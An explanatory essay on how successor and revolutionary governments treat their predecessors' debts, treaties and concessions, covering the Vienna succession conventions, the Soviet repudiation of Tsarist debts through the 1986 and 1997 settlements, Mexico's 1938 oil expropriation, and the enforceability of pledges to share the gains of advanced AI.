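# How revolutionary and successor governments treat their predecessors' obligations

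## Who owes what when a government or a state is replaced

In international law, succession is the passing of rights and obligations from one ruler of a territory to the next. Lawyers distinguish two kinds. In a government succession, new rulers take over the same state by election, coup or revolution. When a revolution drove out the Shah in 1979, Iran got a new government and constitution but remained the same state. In a state succession, one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory, as the Czech Republic and Slovakia did when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992.

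Under the continuity rule, a state remains bound by its obligations, including debts and treaties, when its government changes, however violently. The law professors Ludington and Gulati give the reasoning in *A Convenient Untruth* (2008). A state continues to exist when its government falls, and governments borrow as agents of the state, so each new government inherits the debts of the last. Company law works similarly, since a firm still owes its suppliers after the shareholders replace the chief executive. The best-known application of the rule is the Tinoco award, a 1923 arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica.

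The rule also helps governments borrow, because lenders who stood to lose everything at the next election or coup would charge high interest or refuse to lend. But it means that people who overthrow a dictator may have to keep repaying the loans that paid for the dictator's palaces and weapons. The doctrine of odious debt is an attempt to make an exception for such loans.

States have rarely claimed an exception to the rule that a new government inherits its predecessor's debts. Ludington and Gulati name the Soviets, who disowned the Tsar's debts; Communist China, which refused to pay imperial-era debts; and Iran's revolutionary government, which regarded the Shah's arms debts as odious. Finance ministers and bankers, meeting in London and Paris, dealt with most of these claims, with little involvement from judges.

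The parties sometimes dispute which kind of succession has taken place, because the answer determines who owes what. A state that loses territory may remain the same legal person, in which case lawyers call it the continuator state. When British India divided in 1947, Pakistan claimed that it was automatically a member of the United Nations. The UN Secretariat disagreed, taking the view that India continued with all its treaty rights and obligations, while Pakistan was a new state without the old treaties or seat. A government may want continuity even when the debts are large, because it also brings assets and status.

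### The promises and the ways of breaking them

Promises differ in who can complain when a government breaks them. A loan has a named creditor, a sum and a due date, and usually a clause specifying which country's courts will hear a dispute. A treaty is a promise from one state to another. A concession is a contract that gives a company, often a foreign one, the right to exploit a resource such as an oil field for a term of years, in return for royalties or taxes. A public pledge is looser than any of these. A government or a company announces that it will do something, and there may be nobody who has signed on the other side or paid anything for the promise.

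A government defaults when it fails to pay a debt on time but does not deny owing it. Most defaults end in a negotiated haircut, the share of a claim's value that creditors lose in the settlement. Repudiation is a declaration that the obligation is not owed at all, so the two sides cannot negotiate a settlement until one of them changes its position. Expropriation is a state's taking of private property, with or without compensation. Concessions that end early usually end this way. Expropriation is called nationalization when the state takes ownership or control of a company or a whole industry. A government that nationalizes an oil company may accept that it owes compensation but dispute the amount for years.

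Lenders treat default and repudiation differently. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a loan to a state as partly a form of insurance. Both sides understand that the state may pay less after a bad harvest or a war, and lenders excuse that kind of default. They do not excuse repudiation without such a cause, so in the model a state that values its access to credit never repudiates. Real governments have repudiated debts, especially after revolutions, when the new rulers neither expected to borrow abroad nor much wanted to.

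### The two Vienna conventions

In 1949 the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts treaties, chose "succession of States and Governments" as a subject for codification. The work produced two treaties, in 1978 and 1983, but both deal only with states. Succession of governments has no treaty of its own, so the continuity rule rests on custom, arbitral awards and the writings of lawyers.

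The *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) treats former colonies differently from other new states, giving them what lawyers call a clean slate. Under article 16, a newly independent state need not keep up a treaty merely because it applied to its territory on the day of independence. The rationale is that a colony had no say in what its ruler signed. Article 17 lets the new state join most multilateral treaties by sending a notice, though if only a few states negotiated the treaty, it may need the consent of them all. Treaties with a single partner survive if both sides agree, in words or by conduct. A former colony could therefore stay in a worldwide convention on road traffic and let an unwelcome trade treaty lapse.

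Unlike former colonies, new states that break away from an existing state or emerge when one dissolves remain bound by the old treaties, unless the states concerned agree otherwise or continuing would defeat the treaty's purpose. Some obligations are tied to territory and bind every new state, including former colonies. For example, a succession does not move a boundary fixed by treaty, although it can end an obligation to host a foreign military base.

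Under article 8, an agreement between the old state and the new one to transfer treaty obligations does not by itself bind the new state towards the other parties to those treaties. Under article 9, a new state's unilateral declaration that it will keep its predecessor's treaties does not by itself put them in force either.

The 1983 convention covers state property, archives and debts (United Nations, 1983). It again favours former colonies. None of the colonial power's debt passes to a former colony unless the two states agree, and their agreement must respect the new state's sovereignty over its natural resources and not endanger its economic balance. When part of a state breaks away or a state dissolves, the states concerned may agree to divide the debt however they choose. If they fail to agree, each successor takes an "equitable proportion", which takes into account, in particular,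 the property, rights and interests it receives in relation to the debt.

| Event | Treaties (1978) | State debts (1983) |
|---|---|---|
| A colony becomes independent | No treaty continues automatically; the new state may join most multilateral ones by notice | None passes without an agreement |
| Part of a state breaks away | Treaties continue for the new state, and for the old one in its remaining territory | An equitable proportion passes to the new state |
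| A state dissolves | Treaties continue for each successor | Each successor takes an equitable proportion |
| States unite | Treaties continue, as a rule only in the territory they covered before | All of it passes to the united state |
| Territory moves between existing states | The receiving state's treaties replace those of the ceding state | An equitable proportion passes to the receiving state |

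The words "equitable proportion" allow very different divisions of the same debt. Suppose a state owes 90, including 30 borrowed to build a dam, and dissolves into two states, the larger with twice the population of the smaller. The dam is in the smaller state. Dividing the whole debt by population gives 60 to the larger state and 30 to the smaller. If the smaller state takes on the dam loan and only the rest is divided by population, the larger owes 40 and the smaller 50. The smaller state could answer that the dam supplied power to the whole country, or that it has a third of the people but only a fifth of the income. These are all arguments about equity, and the convention has no formula for choosing among them.

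The 1983 convention excludes most modern borrowing from its definition of state debt. Article 33 limits the term to financial obligations owed to another state, an international organization or another subject of international law, so bonds held by banks, funds and private savers fall outside it. Creditors in general have only article 36, under which a succession does not "as such" affect their rights. The article does not specify which of two new states must pay a bondholder.

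The treaty convention took eighteen years to collect the fifteen ratifications it needed, and entered into force on 6 November 1996. The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, lists 23 parties, most recently Brazil, which ratified in 2019. Eleven of the 23 are in the former Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and Soviet Union, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council has joined.

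The 1983 convention also needs fifteen parties to enter into force and has never had that many. *1983 Vienna Convention on the Succession of States in respect of State Property, Archives, Debt*, a status page of the Centre for International Law in Singapore, lists seven as of 27 March 2026, the same number as in 2009.

Several of the world's main lenders declined from the start to support a text that freed former colonies from colonial debt. According to the editors' note to *United Nations Conference on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (1983), 54 states voted for it, 11 voted against, and 11 abstained. The United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Switzerland were among those against, and Japan abstained.

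Anthony Aust, a former British diplomat and legal adviser, puts more weight on the drafting. In *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives and Debts* (2009), he argues that the text neither recorded existing custom nor made new law that states would generally accept. Its reliance on equity made it too vague to apply, and it gave little help with the breakup of a state because its drafters had concentrated on the simple case of a colony leaving an empire. He also wonders whether general rules suit the subject at all, or whether states have to settle each case as it comes.

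The creditors' dislike explains why rich states stayed out, but not why the former colonies did, even though the text favoured them. Article 4 is probably part of the reason. Under it, the convention applies only to successions after its entry into force, unless the states concerned agree otherwise. Most colonies had become independent well before 1983, so they had little to gain by ratifying. The states that joined between 1991 and 2002 were Croatia, Estonia, Georgia, Macedonia, Slovenia and Ukraine, all of which had recent successions of their own to settle.

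A treaty that is not in force can still influence a bargain. The Czechs and Slovaks favoured a split of roughly two to one, in line with their populations, and Aust traces this to the convention's equitable principles. They were on good terms, though, and had an obvious ratio to use.

### Why a sovereign pays at all

Creditors cannot send bailiffs into a finance ministry, so the rules above would matter little if governments had no reason of their own to follow them. Writers on sovereign debt usually give three reasons: governments want to borrow again, they fear what other states may do, and their assets abroad are exposed to foreign courts.

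Whether the wish to borrow again is enough to make a government pay its debts depends on how much it values future credit and how long lenders would shut it out. Suppose a government owes D, and access to foreign credit is worth b to it each year, starting next year. It values a benefit one year away at δ times the same benefit today. If lenders would shut out a defaulter forever, the government loses bδ/(1 − δ) by refusing to pay, so it pays when that loss exceeds D. With b = 5 and D = 30, a patient government (δ = 0.9) would lose 45 by refusing, so it pays. A government that doubts it will survive the year, and so has a δ of 0.5, would lose only 5, so it refuses. If lenders would shut out a defaulter for only five years, the patient government's loss falls to about 18, and it too does better by refusing.

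Revolutionaries often score low on both counts. They may not expect to last, and some reject foreign finance on principle, which puts b near zero. Researchers disagree about how strongly reputation influences ordinary governments. *The economics and law of sovereign debt and default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) found limited support for the view that governments repay to avoid exclusion from markets, and more for the view that they repay to avoid the damage default does at home. *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* (Eberhardt, 2021) found that reputation was one of the two strongest influences on default in developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2015.

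Before the First World War, creditor powers sometimes responded to a default with military pressure or took control of the debtor's public finances. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier 2005) finds that these "supersanctions" worked for lenders between 1870 and 1913. After creditor powers imposed them, the estimated probability of default on new debt fell by more than 60 percent on average, and the extra interest that the market demanded fell by about 8 percentage points. Countries that gave up control of their finances for a long period could also borrow large new sums. Modern creditors can seldom call on a navy, so they depend on their own governments caring enough to use milder measures, such as imposing trade measures, withholding aid, or refusing to recognize the new government.

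A creditor who sues a foreign state runs into sovereign immunity, which protects a state and its property from suit and seizure in other states' courts. For centuries this protection was close to complete. Courts in the United States, Britain and many other countries now make an exception for commercial activity, on the view that a state that borrows or trades in the market should be liable as a private party would be. Many governments also waive immunity in their loan contracts, typically agreeing to be sued in the United States and Britain, because the waiver makes them more credible to lenders. Winning a judgment is still much easier than collecting on it. Immunity from seizure is a separate and stronger protection. Under US law, a creditor can generally seize a foreign state's property only if it is in the United States and in commercial use there. If the state has not waived its immunity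 from seizure, the property must also have been used for the activity behind the claim, and a loan seldom leaves any property that meets this condition. Creditors cannot seize embassies, and a cautious government can keep its other assets at home. Tomz and Wright (2012) count the shortage of assets to seize among the main reasons sovereign debt is so hard to enforce.

The one other way courts can put pressure on a debtor is by obstructing its dealings with everyone else. Between 2012 and 2014 a hedge fund that held old Argentine bonds won an injunction from a US judge. According to Chabot and Santarosa, the injunction effectively barred Argentina from servicing its debt until it honoured its contracts. This put pressure on Argentina because it wanted to keep paying its other creditors and return to the world's capital markets. A government that no longer wanted to borrow in those markets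 would have had much less to fear from the injunction.

### Promises to share the gains of AI

An AI sharing pledge is a promise that a company or state makes, before the outcome is known, to share the gains of advanced AI with others.

The best-known design for companies is the Windfall Clause, which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed in 2020. GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* describes it as a commitment by AI firms to donate a significant amount of any extremely large profits they make from transformative AI. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on the proposal, says in *The Windfall Clause* that it would in theory be legally binding on the firms that sign it.

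*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each controls 10 units of resources today and has an even chance of pulling decisively ahead. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. An agreement to split the total evenly would give each about 5,000, so both should want to sign, provided they do so while neither knows who will win.

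By the same arithmetic, the promise is weak, because a side confident of taking nearly everything gives up about half of what it could have by keeping its word. The ordinary motives for paying may then all fail at once. Forethought notes that reputational damage and sanctions lose their force against a power that can gain a decisive advantage by breaking the deal. Such a power would hardly need foreign lenders either. Forethought considers substitutes, including growth in small, observable steps that leave each side able to retaliate, and AI systems built to enforce the terms even against their owner.

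An AI sharing pledge also lacks much of what makes a loan enforceable. A bondholder has handed over money and holds a document that states how much is owed and when. The beneficiaries of an AI pledge may have paid nothing, may not know they are beneficiaries, and may have a claim only on profits not yet earned. The continuity rule passes on obligations that already exist in law, so a new government could accept the rule in full and still owe nothing if its predecessor had only announced the pledge.

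A signatory could also lose control of what it promised to share. A government has far more hard power than any company in its territory. As Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes, it can watch an AI company's progress and take the company over by force when it is plainly becoming extremely powerful. The state would then hold the gains, though only the company had signed the pledge. If the state itself made the pledge, a coup, a revolution or an ordinary election could hand the gains to people who had opposed the pledge from the start. Nobody has yet tested whom a pledge binds when control of advanced AI passes to someone who never signed it, but creditors, oil companies and successor governments have been fighting over versions of this question since at least 1898.

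## Soviet Russia cancels the Tsar's debts, 1918 to 1997

In February 1918, three months after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, their government declared that it did not owe the debts of earlier governments. The dispute with the creditors lasted almost eighty years. Denza and Poulsen (2023), in *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts*, call it the longest and most complex in the history of sovereign debt. Eileen Denza negotiated Britain's settlement in 1986 as a Foreign Office lawyer.

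The Soviet government cancelled 60 billion roubles of debt, 44 billion of it domestic and 16 billion foreign, according to the Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans*. France was by far the largest foreign creditor. Oosterlinck's *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (2004) puts France's share of Russian sovereign debt at 40 to 45 percent, while Bonin's *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris* (2018) puts it at four-fifths. The two figures roughly agree if Bonin's refers only to the debt held outside Russia, since foreigners held 49.7 percent of the government's debt in 1913, and four-fifths of that is about 40 percent of the whole.

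The French government had promoted Russian bonds since the 1890s to strengthen its alliance with Russia, and small savers across France had bought them. In a 1919 census of claims, 1.6 million people filed claims. Russian securities made up about 4.5 percent of French private wealth. Most British lending, by contrast, was from government to government, in wartime loans of £500 million to £600 million.

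### A warning and a decree

Lenders had received a warning twelve years earlier. During the revolution of 1905, the St Petersburg Soviet, a council of workers' deputies, joined several socialist parties and a peasants' union in issuing a manifesto on the state's finances. It called on Russians to stop paying the treasury and to withdraw their savings in gold. It ended with a decision not to allow repayment of loans that the government had taken out "while it was clearly and openly waging war against the entire people". *The Financial Manifesto of the St Petersburg Soviet, 1905* (Garvy, 1975) explains that the signatories aimed to bring down the Tsar by draining the gold that backed the currency and ruining the government's credit. The authorities used the manifesto as a pretext to shut the council down.

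Foreign investors could hardly have missed the threat, which a press cable of 18 December 1905 carried as far as New Zealand (Papers Past, *Revolt in Russia*). The following summer, after the Tsar dissolved the first elected parliament, 180 of its members, liberals as well as socialists, signed a second warning. It declared that the Russian people would never recognize loans made without parliament's consent (Alpha History, *The Vyborg Manifesto*, 1906). Investors kept buying Russian bonds. The bond whose price Oosterlinck later studied dates from 1906.

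The decree of 1918 went much further than the first warning, which had covered only loans made during the Tsar's war on his own people. The Central Executive Committee (1918) annulled every state loan of the "landlords" and the "bourgeoisie", with effect from December 1917. This included borrowing for railways and the army, and the debts of the Provisional Government, which had ruled between the Tsar and the Bolsheviks. The decree also cancelled state guarantees of other institutions' loans. It annulled foreign loans without exception, but offered certificates in a new Soviet loan to Russians of small means who held up to 10,000 roubles in bonds.

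Sources date the decree differently, partly because Russia still used the Julian calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one. The chairman of the committee signed the decree on 21 January (3 February in the Western calendar). Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2008) note in *Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun* that *Pravda* printed it on 26 January (8 February). Other sources cite 28 January or its Western equivalent, 10 February.

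In March the British and French governments replied by invoking the continuity rule. They declared that no authority in Russia could repudiate the imperial government's obligations, which would bind whatever state or states came to represent Russia.

### Why the bonds kept half their value

The 1906 bond kept substantial value even after its issuer repudiated it. The day after the repudiation, it traded in Paris at 55 percent of par, or face value, and it lost less than 3 percent in the following week. Through the end of 1919 it never fell below 45 percent of par, and on 21 October 1919 it stood at 62.5 percent.

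To find out why, Oosterlinck collected the bond's daily price on the Paris exchange for 1918 and 1919. The 50-year bond paid 5 percent and was one of the most heavily traded Russian issues. He calculated the return from each working day to the next, picked out the unusually large movements, and looked for events that might explain them. He also listed military events and statements about the debt, then measured how far the price moved over the next one, three and seven days. He included the longer periods because telegrams from Russia could take days or weeks to arrive.

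The repudiation had little effect on the bond's price that day because investors had expected it. Rumours of a draft decree in mid-January had pushed the price from 56 to 50.75 within days. It recovered at the end of the month, when the French government promised to pay the February interest on Russian bonds itself. Until the armistice of November 1918, news from the Western Front explained many of the largest price movements. After that, the Russian civil war mattered most. When the White general Denikin, one of the Bolsheviks' main opponents, reached Orel on his way to Moscow in October 1919, the bond gained almost 8 percent in three days. It lost almost 6 percent in three days after a revolt that December against Admiral Kolchak, another White leader.

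Investors also learned to give promises less weight. After a hint in March 1918 that the Soviets might reverse the decree cancelling the debts, the price of Russian bonds rose about 3 percent over a week. It rose 9 percent after talks in Stockholm in January 1919, but fell slightly when the Soviet foreign minister offered to pay Russia's debts that November.

Some of the results are hard to believe. The bond rose 10 percent in the week after the Bolsheviks shot the Tsar, probably because of French victories on the Western Front, and fell 5 percent on the day Kolchak captured Perm. The market was also very quiet for long stretches, including the months around the repudiation. Oosterlinck could count price changes but not the number of bonds sold, so it is unclear whether a holder with a large block could have sold it at 55 in February 1918.

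Even so, investors had some reason to pay a price near half of par. The Whites might win, and Kolchak had promised to take on the debt. He and the other White leaders needed Allied support. The new states on Russia's borders might also take a share, since the powers had agreed in 1878 that states breaking away from the Ottoman Empire should take a share of its debt. In September 1918 a short-lived Ukrainian government promised money for some of the interest, but bondholders never received any.

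Investors also hoped that France would pay. It had repaid its own citizens about half of what they had lost in Mexico in the 1860s, when Benito Juárez's government disowned the debts of Maximilian, the emperor whom France had installed. It had covered Russian interest payments during the war and continued until the spring of 1918. In September it let investors pay for up to half of a subscription to a French war loan with unpaid Russian coupons, the slips that entitled them to interest. They handed in about 265 million francs' worth. But the government never took over the bonds themselves.

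None of these outcomes had to be certain for the bond to keep a high price. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investors in February 1918 saw four possible outcomes for a bond with a par value of 100:

| Outcome | Chance | Value of the bond | Contribution to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bolsheviks fall and a new government resumes payment | 60% | 80 | 48 |
| The Bolsheviks survive and France buys the bonds at half of par | 10% | 50 | 5 |
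| The Bolsheviks survive and the border states pay a share | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Nobody pays | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 55. If good news from the front then raises the chance of a Bolshevik defeat to 70 percent and lowers the chance of no payment to 10, the price rises to 63. Economists call it a peso problem when a price looks wrong in hindsight because investors allowed for an event that never happened. Many other combinations of chances would also give 55, so the price alone cannot show which hope contributed most.

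To isolate the effect of hopes for a French government rescue, Bernal and his co-authors compared the prices of a 1909 Russian bond in London and Paris. From January 1916 to August 1919, wartime rules stopped anyone from buying a Russian bond in London and selling it in Paris, so the same bond could have a different price in each city. Before the repudiation, the bond's price averaged 72.6 in London and 72.5 in Paris. Afterwards it averaged 44.8 in London and 47.7 in Paris, and the daily movements in the two cities, which had been closely related, became almost independent. British holders had little reason to expect a rescue. After ruling out differences in news, trading volume and currency, Bernal and his co-authors attribute the gap to French investors' hope that their government would step in.

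But the gap was only about 3 points. British investors still paid almost 45 for a bond that their own government was not going to rescue. Most of the value must therefore have come from hopes that investors in both markets shared, above all that the Bolsheviks would lose. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane 2006) separated general shocks to the French market from those specific to the repudiated debt, and again found signs that rescue hopes, negotiations and the civil war affected the debt's price.

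### Claims and counterclaims

The Soviets made their first concession to German creditors. In March 1918, with German troops deep inside its territory, Russia left the First World War under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, and the Soviets agreed to honour German-held bonds. They later promised six billion marks to cover German claims and shipped 121 million gold roubles before Germany's defeat ended the payments. Oosterlinck counts the German bondholders as fully repaid, but Denza and Poulsen think it is unclear whether any of them received the money.

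The Allies also sent troops, including some 40,000 from Britain to support the White armies, but they lost. The intervention gave the Soviets a claim of their own to set against the debt. It also left the bondholders dependent on governments with other priorities. By 1920 British manufacturers wanted Russian orders and millions of people were out of work. Under a trade agreement in 1921, Britain ended its blockade and recognized the Soviet government de facto, as the government actually in control. The Soviets acknowledged only certain trade debts. Both sides agreed not to touch the Tsarist government's accounts at Barings, a London bank, in the hope of a full settlement later.

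That autumn Georgy Chicherin, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote to the Allies that "no people is bound to pay for the chains" it had worn. But he offered to recognize some pre-war debts as a concession. In return the Soviets wanted loans and full diplomatic recognition.

The main attempt at a general settlement came in the spring of 1922, at the Genoa conference on rebuilding Europe's economy. In April the Soviet delegation pleaded changed circumstances, arguing that Russia's ruined economy released it from all its liabilities, which implied that the debts had once been binding. In May it instead rejected the continuity rule altogether, arguing that a revolution breaks with the past, so the government it produces need not respect the obligations of the one it overthrew. Denza and Poulsen conclude that the Soviets cared little about the difference and used whichever argument helped them bargain.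 The Soviets also claimed the old empire's gold and bank balances abroad, treating themselves as successors to its assets but not to its debts.

Maxim Litvinov, Chicherin's deputy, said that the Allies wanted 65 billion gold francs and that Russia's counterclaim, for the damage done by intervention and blockade, was 125 billion. The delegation cited an 1872 award that made Britain pay the United States $15.5 million because the *Alabama*, a ship built in Britain, had raided Union shipping in the American Civil War. The comparison was weak because Britain had breached its declared neutrality in that war but had never been neutral in Russia's. Still, the counterclaim had some merit. In 1924 the Foreign Office's legal adviser privately warned that intervention after Germany's defeat would be hard to defend before an independent tribunal. Foreign Office lawyers reached a similar view in 1972,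 though British ministers never admitted this in public.

David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, offered to cancel part of the war debt, let the Soviets wait ten years before paying for seized property and pre-war bonds, and send disputes over the amounts between governments to arbitration. He expected little money soon, but thought British businesses would be willing to deal with the Soviets if they acknowledged their debts. The Soviets refused arbitration and offered former owners preference in new concessions instead. The French also rejected the plan, fearing that bargaining over debts would weaken creditors everywhere. A further meeting at The Hague also failed.

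Britain's first Labour government came closer to a settlement. It gave the Soviets full legal recognition in 1924 and signed two treaties with them that August. The Soviets agreed to negotiate with the bondholders, and Britain accepted that Russia could not pay them in full. A joint commission would examine claims for seized property. If those talks succeeded, a further treaty would set out the payments and Britain would extend a loan. Claims between the two governments, including the Soviet claim over the intervention, were postponed. The Conservatives called the arrangement a farce, won the election that autumn, and refused to ratify the treaties.

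The French were the next to try to negotiate repayment, at a conference in Paris in 1926. The Soviets offered 60 million francs a year, on condition that France lend the money straight back to finance Russian purchases there. Bonin reports that nothing came of it.

### The Litvinov assignment

The United States did not recognize the Soviet government until November 1933, under President Franklin Roosevelt. Litvinov, by then foreign minister, signed over to the United States the sums that Americans owed to the Soviet government as the successor of earlier Russian governments or as the new owner of nationalized companies. This transfer became known as the Litvinov assignment. The Soviets had little chance of collecting these sums themselves, and left the American government to pursue them in its own courts.

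Two US Supreme Court rulings let the American government collect under the assignment. *United States v. Belmont* (1937) concerned money that a Russian metal company had deposited with a New York banker before the Soviets nationalized it. Lower courts had rejected the American government's claim because New York would not enforce a foreign confiscation. The Supreme Court held that the president could make such an agreement without the Senate's consent, and that it overrode state policy. In *United States v. Pink* (1942) the government won more than $1 million left over from the New York branch of a Russian insurance company. A state court had wanted the money to go to the company's foreign creditors.

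Congress decided in 1955 to distribute the proceeds among Americans with claims against Russia, who recovered only a small part of their losses. None of the money came from the Soviet treasury. It came largely from the property of Russian companies, and some of it at the expense of the companies' former owners and other creditors. Roosevelt and Litvinov had also agreed that the Soviets would pay at least $75 million on the old debts, in the form of extra interest on a new American loan. The two governments never agreed on the loan, and the Soviets did not pay any of that sum.

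### Settling with Britain and France

In 1939 British officials proposed a compromise close to the one that ended the dispute in 1986. It failed because Britain insisted on a small extra payment. After the Second World War the Soviets had little reason to settle, and the British feared what might happen if anyone closely examined the Soviet claim over the intervention. In 1972 the Soviets valued that claim for the first time, at 20.5 billion gold roubles (£2.05 billion).

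The Soviets' need for money grew in the 1980s as the price of their oil exports fell, and they wanted to borrow from Western banks and issue bonds in London. The Bank of England and the Treasury would not allow them to issue sterling bonds until they had dealt with the Tsar's bonds. The Soviets asked for new talks in August 1984, and the two governments signed an agreement in July 1986.

Britain dropped its claims for bonds, debts and property from before 1939, and the Soviets dropped theirs for the intervention, the imperial gold and the frozen bank accounts. Britain handed over £2.65 million from those accounts, a figure Denza proposed and a Bank of England official thought had "a certain spurious authenticity". The rest went to British claimants, who had received £62.4 million by 1993. That was 55 percent of the £114 million face value of the claims Britain accepted. Adjusted for inflation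 since 1917, it was about 2 percent of what Russia had owed them.

British claimants got their money because it had been in British banks since before the decree. The beneficiaries of an AI sharing pledge would have similar protection only if the company or state that made the pledge had already put assets beyond its successor's reach.

France had much less Russian property to draw on, so its settlement required a payment from Moscow. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian Federation, which was also repaying the Soviet Union's own debts, took over the talks. Russia agreed in November 1996 to pay $400 million in eight half-yearly instalments, and the two states signed the final agreement in May 1997. The agreement closed all claims between them from before 9 May 1945, including those of people who had lost property. Russia also gave up its claim to gold it had sent to Germany in 1918,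 which Germany had then surrendered to the Allies. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that a deal covering every dispute could never have brought full repayment, and that it had sought as much as it could get.

Russia wanted access to the French capital market, and the agreement lifted the ban on new Russian shares and bonds that successive French governments had kept in place since the end of the First World War. De Vauplane (1998), in *«Remboursement» des emprunts Russes*, puts the original French losses at 12 billion francs, or 235 billion in 1998 francs. At about 6 francs to the dollar, the $400 million settlement was worth 2.4 billion francs, or 1 percent of the losses in 1998 francs. At the pre-war exchange rate of 5.18 francs to the dollar, the original 12 billion francs were worth $2.3 billion, so France recovered about 17 percent of the face value.

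| | Britain, 1986 | France, 1996 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for claimants | £62.4 million | $400 million |
| Who or what supplied it | Imperial accounts in British banks | The Russian state |
| Share of face value | 55% of accepted claims | About 17% of estimated losses |
| Share after inflation | About 2% | About 1% |
| What Russia gave up | Claims for intervention, gold and bank accounts | Claim to gold |
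| Market reopened to Russia | Sterling bonds in London | Russian securities in Paris |

The British and French percentages of face value are not quite comparable. The British figure excludes holders who had died, lost their papers or failed to apply, while the French figure covers all estimated losses. De Vauplane thought only 2 to 4 million of some 24 million French-held securities still existed in 1998. French holders who had kept their securities therefore recovered a larger share of face value than the overall rate suggests.

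### What the repudiation cost the Soviets

There is good evidence that lenders punished the Soviets. Britain and France kept Russian bonds off their markets for most of the century, and the Soviet economy had little access to international capital markets for many years after the 1922 Genoa conference. Russia's share of world trade in the 1920s was also less than a third of its 1914 level, but this is weaker evidence because exports had already collapsed during the First World War, and civil war and famine followed.

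*Reasserting debt repudiation ends with success* (2017), an article in International Viewpoint, a socialist magazine that favours repudiation, argues that the Soviet Union could still borrow abroad. It lists a credit agreement with German banks in 1926, £10 million from Midland Bank in 1927, 100 million schillings from the city of Vienna the same year, and 20 million kroner from Norway in 1929. In 1934 the United States set up a bank to finance trade with the Soviet Union, and France offered loans for Soviet purchases of French goods. The article also quotes Alexander Sack, the émigré jurist best known for the doctrine of odious debt, who detested the Soviet regime but conceded in the late 1930s that it could get commercial credit almost for the asking without having paid any of the old claims.

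The two accounts largely describe different kinds of credit. Foreign banks and governments were willing to finance exports to Russia because their own manufacturers wanted the orders and the loans were fairly small. The Soviets could not sell long-term bonds to millions of savers, as the Tsars had. But they also no longer paid interest on the foreign debt of 16 billion roubles, which at 5 percent would have cost 800 million roubles a year. The Midland credit was worth about 100 million gold roubles, an eighth of that sum. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from repudiation, since creditors knew that Russia could not pay in full and would have accepted less.

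The Soviets wanted long-term credit, and in 1921, 1924, 1926 and 1933 they offered to pay something towards the old debts in exchange for new loans. Their creditors wanted the debts acknowledged first. The Soviets refused to do this before they had the money, because acknowledgement was their best bargaining chip.

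## Mexico takes over foreign oil companies, 1938 to 1947

Mexico took over most of its foreign-owned oil industry in March 1938 and, unlike the Soviets, acknowledged from the first day that it owed compensation. The dispute was about how much it owed, for what, and how soon. The last of the companies settled nine years later.

Mexican Eagle, a subsidiary of Royal Dutch/Shell, produced more than 60 percent of Mexico's oil, according to the State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. American companies produced about 30 percent, and the largest belonged to Standard Oil of New Jersey, or Jersey Standard, a forerunner of ExxonMobil. President Lázaro Cárdenas was elected in 1934, but his government belonged to the regime that emerged from the Mexican Revolution of 1910 to 1920. The companies relied on promises made both before and after that revolution.

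### What earlier governments had promised

Porfirio Díaz, the dictator the revolution overthrew in 1911, had let landowners own the oil beneath their land, and foreign companies bought and leased land on those terms. Article 27 of the 1917 constitution declared that the subsoil belonged to the nation but did not settle whether companies would lose oil they already owned.

In 1923 Mexican negotiators assured the United States that the government would not apply Article 27 retroactively to land where a company had drilled, or taken some other definite step towards producing oil, before the constitution came into force. The United States then recognized the government of President Álvaro Obregón. But the negotiators recorded the assurance in the minutes of their talks, the Bucareli conferences, not in a treaty.

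Obregón's successor, Plutarco Elías Calles, signed a law in 1925 that replaced the old titles with fifty-year concessions. The Supreme Court ruled against the time limit in November 1927, and Calles reached an understanding with the American ambassador, Dwight Morrow. A revised law in 1928 gave companies concessions without a time limit for land they had worked before the constitution. The State Department says the Calles-Morrow agreement reaffirmed the companies' rights but eased the tension only for a time.

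None of this ruled out expropriation with compensation, a power that earlier Mexican governments had never given up. Cárdenas based his decree taking over the companies on another paragraph of Article 27, on the constitution's labour provisions and on an expropriation law of November 1936, as Friede (1939) explained in *Der neue mexikanische Erdölstreit*. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, accepted that any state may expropriate property for a public purpose if it pays.

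Standard Oil complained in *The Reply to Mexico* that the Mexican government denied owing anything for oil still in the ground. If the companies owned that oil, or held a permanent right to extract it, Mexico would break the understandings of 1923 and 1928 by paying only for wells, pipelines and refineries. The Mexican courts were moving in the government's favour. According to *The Expropriation of Oil Properties by Mexico* (1938), in May 1938 the Supreme Court in effect overruled its own earlier decisions when it ruled on an old petition from a Jersey Standard subsidiary.

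### From a pay claim to a decree

*The Empire Struck Back*, by the economic historian Noel Maurer (2011), challenges most of the usual account of the expropriation, including the idea that Cárdenas had planned it. Maurer argues that it began as a labour dispute that escalated out of control.

In November 1936 the oil workers' union demanded an $8.3 million pay rise, longer holidays, health insurance, severance pay, and control of hiring for all but 110 jobs in the industry. The companies complained that the draft contract ran to 165 pages and that they had ten days to approve it. After a strike in 1937, Cárdenas appointed a commission, which reported in August that the companies could afford $7.3 million. In December the federal labour board awarded the workers that sum and more say over staffing.

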